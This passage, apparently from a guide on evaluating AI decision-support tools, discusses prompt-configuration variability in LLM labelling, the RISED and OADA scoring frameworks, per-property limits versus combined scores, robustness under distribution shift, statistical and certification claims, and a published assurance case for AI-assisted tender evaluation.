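The largest gap also tends to grow with the number of groups, because the model will do unusually well or badly on some of them by chance. In a US health survey from 2024, Bellibatlu and colleagues found a gap of 0.328, which fell to 0.221 when they left out the groups with fewer than 30 patients. That was still more than four times the limit, so the model failed even without the smallest groups.

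### Changed prompts and settings

The output of a tool built on a language model also depends on its prompt and settings, which an organisation can change without retraining the model. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much these choices matter by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Officials could use such labels to see which issues get attention in Parliament.

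Yorke compared eight configurations that a sensible team might choose. One left out the worked examples, another asked the model to reason before answering, and another told it which historical period the questions came from. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so accuracy was the share of the model's labels that matched theirs.

Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the label differed between configurations on 24.3% of questions. Accuracy changed little because each configuration gained matches on some questions and lost them on others. One output was missing, so the full comparison covers 1,199 questions.

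| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, and matching the human coders | 717 | 59.8% |
| All the same, but not matching | 191 | 15.9% |
| Not all the same, some matching | 215 | 17.9% |
| Not all the same, none matching | 76 | 6.3% |

All eight configurations gave the same label on 908 questions, but on 191 of these, more than one in five, that label differed from the human coders' label. An evaluator who checked only whether the labels stayed the same would have counted those 191 as successes. The configurations all used the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes.

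The human labels may also be wrong. In one question, an MP asked for support for women facing violence at home and described a refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five configurations labelled it "Law and Crime", while the other three chose "Social Welfare". Both labels are reasonable. The 191 questions are therefore possible errors for someone to examine.

The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, so a report that only named them would be robust to the changing labels. However, International Affairs overtook Government Operations under three configurations, so a report on which topic came first would not be robust.

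Labels can vary even when the settings stay the same. Yorke ran the default configuration five times with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is meant to make the output as predictable as possible. Pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels. The other configurations differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, which suggests that most of those differences were more than random variation. However, Yorke did the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment, and the provider could have updated the model in between.

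A better test would run the repeats and the alternative configurations in the same period, on a fixed version of the model. The evaluator should also keep every raw output. Yorke tried 17 configurations but lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and could analyse only the eight whose labels and scores survived.

Evaluators can also make a tool look better by dropping the difficult cases. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. This removed half of the questions about public lands. If people labelled the 291 excluded questions, the evaluator would have to test those labels too, as with any deferred cases.

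The largest differences came from a rule for choosing which outputs a person should review. Yorke took a score from the model's probabilities for the topic codes and marked an output for review if the score was below 0.99. With the default configuration, the rule marked 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the unmarked outputs was 83.6%, so the rule was fairly good at finding doubtful labels. Across all eight configurations, the share of outputs marked for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

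The lowest figure came from a configuration that asked the model to reason step by step. Accuracy among its unmarked outputs was 68.7%, almost the same as the 68.5% for all its outputs, so applying the rule barely improved accuracy. When the reasoning comes before the answer, Yorke's procedure may read the probability before the model has given its final label, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident.

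The fault may lie in how the software extracts the score, but it would still affect an organisation that relied on the rule. If the organisation tested the rule with the default prompt and then switched to step-by-step reasoning, the rule would send about 11 of 1,200 outputs for review instead of about 430, while overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point. After any change to the prompt, settings or model version, the evaluator should therefore measure the share of cases sent for review and the error rate among the rest, as well as accuracy.

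## Deciding between separate verdicts and one combined score

By this stage, an evaluator may have a dozen results for one tool, some good and some bad. The evaluator can give each property its own verdict and require the tool to pass them all, or combine the results into one score with a single pass threshold. The two methods can lead to different decisions about a tool that is strong in one property and weak in another.

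### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose an evaluator scores two invented tools from 0 to 100 on each property.

| | Predictive quality | Safety behaviour | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Tool F | 95 | 90 | 25 | 70 |

Tool F predicts very well and does little harm at the hospital that tested it, but it performs much worse at other hospitals. If a hospital requires a score of at least 60 on each property, E passes and F fails. If it requires only an average of 60, both pass, because F's high score for predictive quality offsets its low score for robustness, even though F's good predictions at the first hospital don't help patients at a second.

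The weights can also decide which tool scores higher. If predictive quality counts for 50%, safety behaviour for 30% and robustness for 20%, F scores 79.5 and E still scores 70. If predictive quality and robustness swap weights, F scores only 58.5. The choice of scale also affects the total, since an AUROC of 0.80 could count as 80 points, or as 60 if guessing (0.50) counts as zero. These choices determine how much robustness a hospital would give up for a better AUROC, but a reader who sees only the total can't find or challenge them.

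Some combined scores limit this kind of compensation. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, is 70 for E and about 60 for F. Using the lowest score as the combined score gives 70 for E and 25 for F. But requiring the lowest score to reach a minimum is the same as requiring every score to reach it, so using the lowest score amounts to giving separate verdicts.

The properties also need different evidence. An AUROC requires scores and outcomes, a harm-weighted error measure requires an agreed ratio of harms, and a robustness result usually requires records from another place or time. If those records don't exist yet, the evaluator can report robustness as untested in a separate verdict, but would have to guess a value to include it in an average.

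Different failures also have different remedies. If re-encoding the inputs changes too many decisions, Bellibatlu and colleagues advise developers to find out which kind of re-encoding is responsible and retrain the model with examples of it. If the model ranks one group of patients badly, developers should check whether the training data contained enough of those patients. If it is too slow, they may need a smaller model. Developers who see only that a combined score has fallen from 70 to 62 can't tell which remedy they need. Fixing one problem can create another, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend repeating every test after a repair.

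### How RISED reaches its verdicts

RISED, their framework, is a detailed example of separate verdicts. It has five dimensions, each with two measures and default limits.

| Dimension | What it measures | Default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether re-encoded or noisy inputs change decisions | Fewer than 5% of decisions flip on average; rank correlation above 0.95 |
| Inclusivity | Whether the model works equally well for different groups | AUROC gap of at most 0.05; calibration error of at most 0.10 in each group |
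| Sensitivity | Whether moving the threshold changes decisions | At most 10% of decisions flip; at most 15% of scores near the threshold |
| Equity | Whether scores follow patients' medical need | Correlation with need of at least 0.70; gap of at most 0.10 in each group |
| Deployability | Whether the model is fast and its explanations are consistent | At most 500 milliseconds per batch; consistent explanations for at least 80% of patients |

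"Sensitivity" here does not mean the share of events a tool catches. An explanation counts as consistent if the most important input to a patient's score is among the three most important inputs overall.

The equity result never blocks a tool, because it depends heavily on how the evaluator measures need. In the Diabetes 130 data from US hospitals, the correlation was 0.149 when the measure of need was the outcome itself and 0.762 when it was the number of inpatient stays. The model also used inpatient stays as an input, so the higher figure is partly circular. Bellibatlu and colleagues would prefer an independent measure, such as the urgency level a nurse assigns on arrival.

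A tool must pass the other four dimensions. For the main measures of Reliability, Inclusivity and Sensitivity, the software resamples the test patients 1,000 times to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The tool passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval includes the limit, the verdict is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more test data. In the artificial patient records, for example, the AUROC gap was 0.059, above the limit of 0.05, but the interval ran from 0.042 to 0.066, so the verdict was inconclusive.

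The four dimensions involve eight tests, which makes a failure by chance more likely than with a single test. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. They sort the eight p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if only chance were involved, from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/8 (0.00625), the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one is too large. A dimension fails only if its result is still significant after this correction and also counts as a failure under the interval rule.

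The published p-values are confusing, however. For both input flips and speed, the stated hypothesis is that the model breaks the limit, and both p-values are below 0.001, yet the model fails on input flips and passes on speed. The confidence intervals are a clearer basis for the verdicts.

### What the cohort results show about separability

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the tests on seven health data sets and three from credit and income prediction.

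| Data set (outcome) | AUROC | Input flips | AUROC gap | Worst threshold flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records (adverse event) | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| UCI Heart Disease (heart disease) | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Diabetes 130 (readmission) | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| NHIS 2024 (heart disease) | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
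| NHIS 2023 (diabetes) | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023 (diabetes) | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| BRFSS 2024 (heart disease) | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 0.655 | 0.9%, pass | 0.059, inconclusive | 88.5%, fail |
| Adult Income (income) | 0.890 | 1.2%, pass | 0.108, fail | 33.9%, fail |
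| Folktables (income) | 0.866 | 2.1%, pass | 0.053, inconclusive | 39.4%, fail |

NHIS, NHANES and BRFSS are US health surveys. All seven health models passed on Deployability, so none of the failures came from speed or explanations.

The NHANES model had the highest AUROC and no outright failures. Its inputs included HbA1c, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, so predicting a diagnosis was fairly easy. The test set had only 820 patients, and the interval for threshold flips, 7.8% to 11.6%, included the 10% limit. The BRFSS survey dropped its questions about high blood pressure and cholesterol in 2024. Without them, the BRFSS model had more threshold flips than the model for any other health data set.

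Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the Diabetes 130 results as evidence that the dimensions are separable, because the model passed one easily and failed two decisively. But the pass and one of the failures, both flip results, probably have the same cause, which a single plot of the model's scores would show. Readmission was fairly rare, so nearly all the scores were well below the reference threshold of 0.50, but about half were above 0.10, the lowest threshold tested.

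The measures are also correlated with predictive quality. Across the ten data sets, the rank correlation between AUROC and worst threshold flips is −0.77, so models that ranked cases better usually had fewer threshold flips. The correlation between AUROC and input flips is +0.64, so these models were also usually less stable under noise. Ten data sets are too few to estimate either relationship precisely.

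The three models trained on the same artificial records provide better evidence because their AUROCs were almost equal. The random forest had the fewest input flips (1.9%) but the most threshold flips (30.6%). XGBoost had the most input flips (6.4%) but fewer threshold flips (19.9%). An evaluator could not have predicted either flip rate from the AUROC or from the other flip rate.

The verdicts depend on the default limits. XGBoost failed on input flips with a limit of 5% but would have passed with 7.5%. RISED also has no limit on overall AUROC and no measure that weights errors by harm, so a tool could pass every gate while predicting badly or making very harmful errors. The results therefore show that a tool can be stable in one way but not in another, but not whether safety behaviour is separate from predictive quality. The chest X-ray networks that Wiggerthale and colleagues tested are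 better evidence on that point, since two had almost the same accuracy but one had about 50% more expected risk than the other.

### OADA's combined score

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, proposes a framework, OADA, that combines four results into a deployment assurance score:

score = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

The fairness disagreement index (FDI) is high when different fairness measures give conflicting results for the same tool. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps between demographic groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. TSZ measures how fast the FDI changes as the decision threshold moves. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1, and a higher score is better.

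Each tool also gets one of five readiness classes, from best to worst: Deployable, Restricted, Reassessment Required, Escalated Governance and Blocked Deployment. Each class leads to an action, such as closer oversight or suspension, which is useful because a verdict has little effect if nobody knows how to respond to it. Alsayed intends the score and classes to support human judgement, not to automate the decision.

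Threshold stability zones show where a small change in the threshold makes fairness measures disagree much more. In Alsayed's face-recognition example, the tool is blocked at thresholds from 0.20 to 0.35 and deployable from 0.78 to 0.90, with the other classes in between. The good result at high thresholds needs checking against the number of missed cases, because at a high enough threshold a tool flags almost nobody in any group, which makes the groups' error rates similar even though the tool is nearly useless.

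Alsayed compares an original model with two versions meant to be fairer. One is trained on balanced batches, and the other is trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult cases.

| | Original | Balanced batches | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| Average false-negative rate | 42.9% | 40.1% | 50.8% |
| Average false-positive rate | 10.8% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
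| Published score | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Readiness class | Escalated Governance | Restricted | Reassessment Required |

Balancing the batches improved every figure, so almost any method would rate that model higher. The focal-loss model made more errors of both kinds than the original, and its gap in false-negative rates was slightly larger. It still got a higher score and a milder class, because its fairness measures differed a little less from one another and changed more slowly with the threshold. The formula does not include accuracy or average error rates, so it couldn't penalise the extra errors. Separate limits on false negatives and false positives would have revealed them.

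Alsayed assigns the weights by judgement and doesn't test other values. No single set of non-negative weights produces all three published scores. If the weights differed between models, the scores would not be comparable.

The OADA example shows that a combined score can rise even when a model's improvements matter less than the ways it got worse. It doesn't show that every combined score is bad, because evaluators could include error rates in the formula and publish its weights.

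### Does a decision need one expected utility?

A hospital has to decide whether to use a tool, and decision theory offers a serious argument for combining the tool's predictive quality, safety and robustness into one score. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

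Fixed limits can lead to choices that no reasonable utility function would support. Under a 10% limit on missed events, a tool that misses 9.9% passes, while tools that miss 10.1% and 40% both fail. The limit would also reject a tool that misses 11% of events even if doctors working without it miss 30%, which would leave patients worse off.

The argument is convincing about the final choice, but it doesn't support averaging test results. Expected utility adds up consequences for people, which an AUROC doesn't measure. To calculate expected utility, the hospital needs the tool's error rates under each set of conditions, the probability of those conditions and the harm from each error. For example, Tool B has a lower expected harm than Tool A if the chance of conditions like the second site's is below 56%. The hospital can work this out only if the evaluator reports the results for each site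 separately.

A score that only correlates with the real outcome is no substitute for expected utility. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, studies how much someone can lose by choosing with a stand-in, such as a simulator, instead of real trials. In one example, two stand-ins both have a correlation of 0.954 with the real success rates of three candidates on three tasks. Compared with the best choices, picking a candidate for each task loses 6.7 percentage points of success with one stand-in and 20 points with the other.

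Viola also calculates the largest loss that a given correlation allows. With 15 or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 gives no guarantee about the loss. Of 51 correlations published in 11 papers on evaluating robots, none guaranteed a loss of five points or less, and even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases, and the expected loss is much smaller when the stand-in's errors are small and random. But they show that a combined score can correlate very closely with what matters and still lead to a bad choice.

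Limits are useful even to a hospital that accepts expected utility. An evaluator often reports to several hospitals with different patients and different views of harm, so no single utility function suits them all. An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. A limit that everyone agreed on before the test is harder to dismiss afterwards than an estimate with many adjustable parts.

A sensible procedure is to use limits to rule out tools that nobody should accept, then choose among the rest by expected cost. The hospital can avoid the worst results of fixed limits by including a comparison with current practice, for example by requiring a tool to miss at most 10% of events or at most half as many as doctors miss without it. The tool with the lowest expected cost may still break a limit, so the hospital should estimate the loss from excluding it when setting the limits.

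### How often a good tool fails eight gates

Requiring a tool to pass every test can reject many good tools. If a good tool has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent gates, its chance of passing them all is

0.95⁸ = 0.66

About one in three good tools would not pass, and with 20 gates, nearly two in three would not. Developers could waste months trying to fix sound tools, and patients would have to wait for tools that could help them.

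Real gates are rarely independent, because they use the same patients and scores. If each gate still has a 5% failure rate, the chance of passing all eight ranges from 60%, if no two failures coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Dependence may reduce the problem, but an evaluator can't assume that it will.

Collecting more test data is a more reliable solution. A tool needs a 99.4% chance of passing each gate to have a 95% chance of passing all eight independent gates. If the gates use 95% confidence intervals and the tool's true results are well within the limits, reaching 99.4% takes only about 50% more test cases.

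The inconclusive verdict also makes the problem less serious. When a good tool does not pass, its interval will almost always include the limit. Under RISED's rule, nearly all of the 34% would therefore be inconclusive, and the evaluator would collect more data instead of rejecting the tool.

Strict gates also limit false approvals. A tool that truly breaks one limit can be approved only if it passes that gate by luck. With a 95% interval, the chance of this is about 2.5% at most, however many other gates there are. An evaluator who requires a tool to pass every gate therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple tests to control false approvals. The Holm–Bonferroni correction in RISED protects against false failures, which mainly helps suppliers.

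This protection disappears if a supplier advertises individual passes. A tool that is exactly at the limit on eight independent measures has about an 18% chance of at least one undeserved pass, which the supplier could quote alone. Each extra gate also requires the hospital to collect more data or reject more good tools, so the hospital should include a gate only if it would turn a tool down for failing it.

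### Whether accuracy already predicts robustness

The tools that predict best on familiar data often predict best elsewhere too, and when they do, a separate robustness test adds little. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. On a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the results usually fell close to a straight line.

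For 1,060 models that classified small photographs, the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data explained 99.7% of the variation on a newly collected test set. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. The pattern held across model types, amounts of training data and lengths of training. In these cases, improving a model's accuracy on familiar data reliably improved its accuracy on new data.

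*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses the line to define robustness beyond what accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy that the line predicts from familiar data

If the line predicts 70% accuracy on new data and a model gets 74%, its effective robustness is four points. A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on new data than its competitors, so the paper also measures relative robustness, which is how much a change to a model improves its accuracy on new data. Few of the 204 models it tested did well on both measures. On this evidence, developers had seldom achieved robustness separately from accuracy.

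An evaluator can use a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data to predict which model is likely to do better, but not whether any of them is good enough. Miller and colleagues found large drops in accuracy even where the line fitted almost perfectly. They also found cases where it didn't fit, including one from medicine. Among models that detected breast cancer in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The new hospital stained and photographed its slides differently.

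Later work suggests that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can hide failures even where it fits. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether chest X-rays showed a medical finding. On 71,433 X-rays from a new source, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of these X-rays on which the correlation was negative, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on these images.

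They used some models to choose the images and others to check the result, so the pattern wasn't an accident of particular models. The correlation stayed strong and positive when images were selected at random. The images chosen using the models also included a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs (68%, compared with 61% overall).

The search behind the 77% figure was designed to find as negative a correlation as possible, so the figure does not estimate how many patients a more accurate model would harm. More accurate models still tended to do better on the X-rays as a whole. In a data set of drawings, the pattern appeared in only about 6% of images. Models that learned from both images and text did not show this reversal, though some of the test images may have been in their training data.

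Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. In the paper, that range is the share of images with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Such a correlation means that models that are better on average tend to do worse on those images, but the best model isn't necessarily the worst on them.

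A common cause of these failures is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps a model in training but doesn't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many standard tests don't change such patterns enough to reveal the problem. They show that if a test can reliably detect a model's dependence on these patterns, accuracy on familiar data shouldn't have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on new data.

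If they are right, a neat line may reflect the test more than the models. But their argument applies only to spurious correlations, so a hospital mainly concerned about slightly different cameras may well see the line that Miller and colleagues found. The disagreement is therefore partly about which changes a tool will face, which an evaluator seldom knows in advance.

Two other tests suggest when the line is likely to fail. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) changed how often each label occurred in data from different sources. The size of that change reliably predicted a model's worst-group accuracy afterwards, but the model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how well models will do on new data. The methods failed when the data contained subgroups with strong spurious correlations, but worked fairly well on subgroups without them.

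All of these studies measure accuracy, so even a perfect linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data would not show whether a tool's probabilities stay calibrated or its errors become more harmful. An evaluator can reasonably use results on familiar data to decide which tools to test further, but still needs to test a tool at a new hospital before that hospital relies on it.

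## Deciding what may be claimed, from test result to certification

If a tool misses 25 of 500 events in a successful test, the test alone supports only the claim that it missed those 25. The supplier needs further assumptions, further evidence or a decision by an authority before claiming that the tool misses fewer than 7% of events, that it is safe to use on a ward, or that it is certified.

### Four kinds of claim

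Tool B's 25 misses at the first site are a result on one data set. Anyone who ran the test and can produce the records may state that result, and later results elsewhere can't make it false.

A statistical guarantee covers cases that nobody has tested yet. From 25 misses in 500 events, an evaluator can be 95% confident that Tool B's true miss rate is below about 7%, provided that the events are independent and come from the same population as future ones. Whoever states the guarantee has to justify those assumptions. Tool B later missed 35% of events at the second site. The calculation was correct, but it didn't apply to that site because the patients there were not from the population tested.

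An assurance-case claim covers a system in use, including its staff and procedures. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, gives a standard version: the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish what an evaluator measured from the useful claim that someone draws from it. A hospital might measure, for example, that nurses opened 95% of alerts within ten minutes. To claim that patients with sepsis get treatment in time, it would also need evidence that opening an alert leads to treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask whether the evidence fits the opposite claim equally well. A month without incident reports, for example, could come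 from a safe ward or from an unsafe one where nobody reports incidents.

The organisation that controls the staffing and procedures should make this claim, since a supplier can't promise that hospital staff will respond to alerts. An independent assessor should then check the claim. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) favours outside assessors because insiders can have conflicts of interest, though it notes that outsiders may lack access to important data. The researchers tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that the method is usable, but it doesn't show that outsiders reach better conclusions than insiders.

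Certification gives a product "legal recognition by a certification authority" (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026, *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*), and it applies only to what that authority examined. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A supplier therefore couldn't properly describe the neural network in Pai's taxiing alert as FAA-certified on its own.

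| Claim | Example | What it adds | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Tool B missed 25 of 500 events at the first site | Nothing beyond the cases tested | Whoever ran the test |
| Statistical guarantee | Tool B misses fewer than 7% of events among similar patients, with 95% confidence | Untested cases from the same population | An evaluator who can justify the assumptions |
| Assurance-case claim | The ward is acceptably safe with Tool B, its current staff and its current procedures | People, hazards and working conditions | The organisation responsible for the use, after independent review |
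| Certification | The product meets the authority's requirements | A legal decision | An authorised body |

Certification adds legal force but no new test data, and an authority can overlook a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft accidents involving software failures to mistakes in working out what the system had to do, rather than to software that didn't meet its specification. Their main example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but the safety analysis hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

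### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a system passes every trial in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. One hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. For Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the formula gives 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 trials.

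A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, it has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 trials without a failure. An evaluator can make a good system more likely to pass by allowing a few failures, but the test then needs more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a quarter of the permitted failure rate passes |
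|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test. Starting with 15,000 trials and adding more whenever a failure occurs gives a bad system extra chances to pass. If developers change the system to fix a failure, the earlier trials apply only to the old version, so the count starts again.

The trials also have to come from the real operating conditions, in realistic proportions. Suppose 5% of approaches are in fog, but the evaluator tests only in clear weather. The system could pass all 15,000 trials and still fail on every foggy approach. Its overall failure rate would then be 5%, or 250 times the limit. Simulator trials have a similar weakness. They support a guarantee only about the simulated airport, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that the real one behaves the same way.

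Testing alone cannot realistically show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure that must occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system. Engineers normally supplement tests with detailed knowledge of how a system works, but they seldom have this knowledge for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby think that random tests and other methods that treat the model as a black box provide very little confidence for critical uses.

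Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's output and that engineers can verify more thoroughly. If a guard caught nine in ten of the taxiing system's failures, the system without the guard would be allowed to fail up to 20 times in 10,000, and 1,500 failure-free trials would be enough to show it met this limit. But the evaluator would also have to show that the guard catches nine in ten of this system's actual failures. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that two components fail independently, since the fog that hides a sign from one camera may also hide it from another.

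### From the tool to the tool and its user

In decision support, the second check is usually a person. Suppose a doctor alone finds 80% of events and a tool finds 90%. If their errors are independent and either can trigger treatment, together they miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of events and find 98%. But if the doctor stops looking when the tool gives no alert, the two together find at most 90%.

Both results come from the same formula:

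share found together = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of events the tool flags, a is the share of those flags the doctor acts on, and b is the share of the tool's misses the doctor finds anyway.

| Situation, with s = 90% | a | b | Found together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, and the doctor acts on every correct flag | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| The tool's misses are also hard for the doctor | 100% | 30% | 93% |
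| The doctor stops looking when the tool is silent | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| The doctor also dismisses one correct flag in ten | 90% | 0% | 81% |

In the last row, the hospital's tool finds 90% of events, but patients are hardly better off than they would be with the doctor alone.

A combined rate of 90% could mean that the doctor has stopped looking, or that the doctor searches every record carefully but finds only events the tool has already flagged. New procedures can help in the first case, but a doctor with the same blind spots as the tool needs a different kind of check. An evaluator can distinguish the two explanations by giving the cases the tool missed to similar doctors who work without it.

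Treating a patient whenever either the doctor or the tool flags them also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of people without the condition and their errors are independent, 19% of people without the condition get treated. A supplier who advertises the 98% should also report this false-alarm rate.

To measure how a tool affects decisions, researchers can randomly assign comparable cases to staff with and without it, then compare missed events, false alarms and the time taken. They should report a and b separately, because the overall result may not last if staff come to trust the tool more. Estimating b precisely requires many events, because a tool with a 90% detection rate misses only 50 out of 500. If staff find half of those 50, the 95% interval for b runs from about 36% to 64%.

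Researchers could save time by including more events in the study than usual, but staff who know that half the cases contain one may search harder than they would on a normal shift, and the study would then overestimate b. It is safer to use a realistic share of events, or at least not to tell staff the share and to check the results later in ordinary use.

A tool can also change how much staff see for themselves. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, give the example of automation in intensive care that takes nurses away from the bedside. Even an alert nurse who spends less time with patients has fewer chances to notice what the tool has missed.

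Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from a programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Only one, about AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used a method for studying the wider work system, which involved interviewing and observing people at work. The figure can't be applied to decision-support tools in general, because the projects came from a single programme and many concerned robots or vehicles. The review does show that safety assurance specialists can easily focus on the technology and neglect the people around it.

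### A published assurance case for tender evaluation

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance case for a tool that helps a government assess supplier bids. Normally, two people score each bid independently and settle differences through discussion or with a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one reviewer. It received the bid and the scoring rules but was not trained on past decisions. Such training could have made it agree with people simply by copying them.

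Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so Lee and colleagues compared the old process, which uses two human reviewers, with a new one in which an AI replaces one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the reviewers' decisions were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases with the AI and 3.0% without it. Lee and colleagues report that the 2.8% was below a limit of 5% with 95% confidence. Their main claim is that the process with AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the human one, and they conclude that the government can safely adopt the tool.

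The confidence claim doesn't follow from 200 tenders. The 2.8% figure can't come from a simple count of inconsistent tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. With either five or six inconsistent tenders, the exact upper bound is above the limit.

| Inconsistent tenders out of 200 | Rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 5.8% |

Lee and colleagues used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases. With a rate of 2.8% and 200 cases, this would give an upper bound of about 4.7%, just below the 5% limit. But resampling tends to understate uncertainty when the sample has only five or six inconsistent cases. At the observed rate, the exact method would require about 290 independent tenders to support the 5% limit.

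The 2.8% could instead be an average over several scores for each tender. If it meant 28 inconsistencies in 1,000 scores, with five scores per tender, the upper bound would be below 4%. But that calculation treats the five scores as independent, and a confusing bid could easily cause disagreement on all of them. The assurance case should therefore state exactly what the evaluators counted and how many independent tenders the count came from.

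It is also unclear what the 5% limit applies to. Lee and colleagues first define it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but then compare it with the 2.8%, which is the AI process's own rate. A limit of 5 percentage points on the difference would be very generous, because the AI process could be inconsistent 8% of the time, against 3% for the human process, and still pass.

The observed difference of −0.2 points is weak evidence that the AI process is no worse. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples of 200, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is about +2.6 points, so the AI process could plausibly be almost twice as inconsistent as the human one. Ruling out an increase of more than one point would take roughly 1,100 tenders for each process, assuming the same rates. Testing both processes on the same tenders could reduce that number if both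 tended to be inconsistent on the same bids.

A larger sample wouldn't show whether the scores are good, because two reviewers can agree on a bad one. Yorke's configurations sometimes agreed on a label that the human coders hadn't chosen. The reviewers in the test also worked independently, but the tool is meant to give the remaining human reviewer assessments and reasons. If that reviewer reads the AI's assessment before scoring, the two will probably agree more often, even if the scores get worse. Evaluators should therefore test the process in the order staff will use it.

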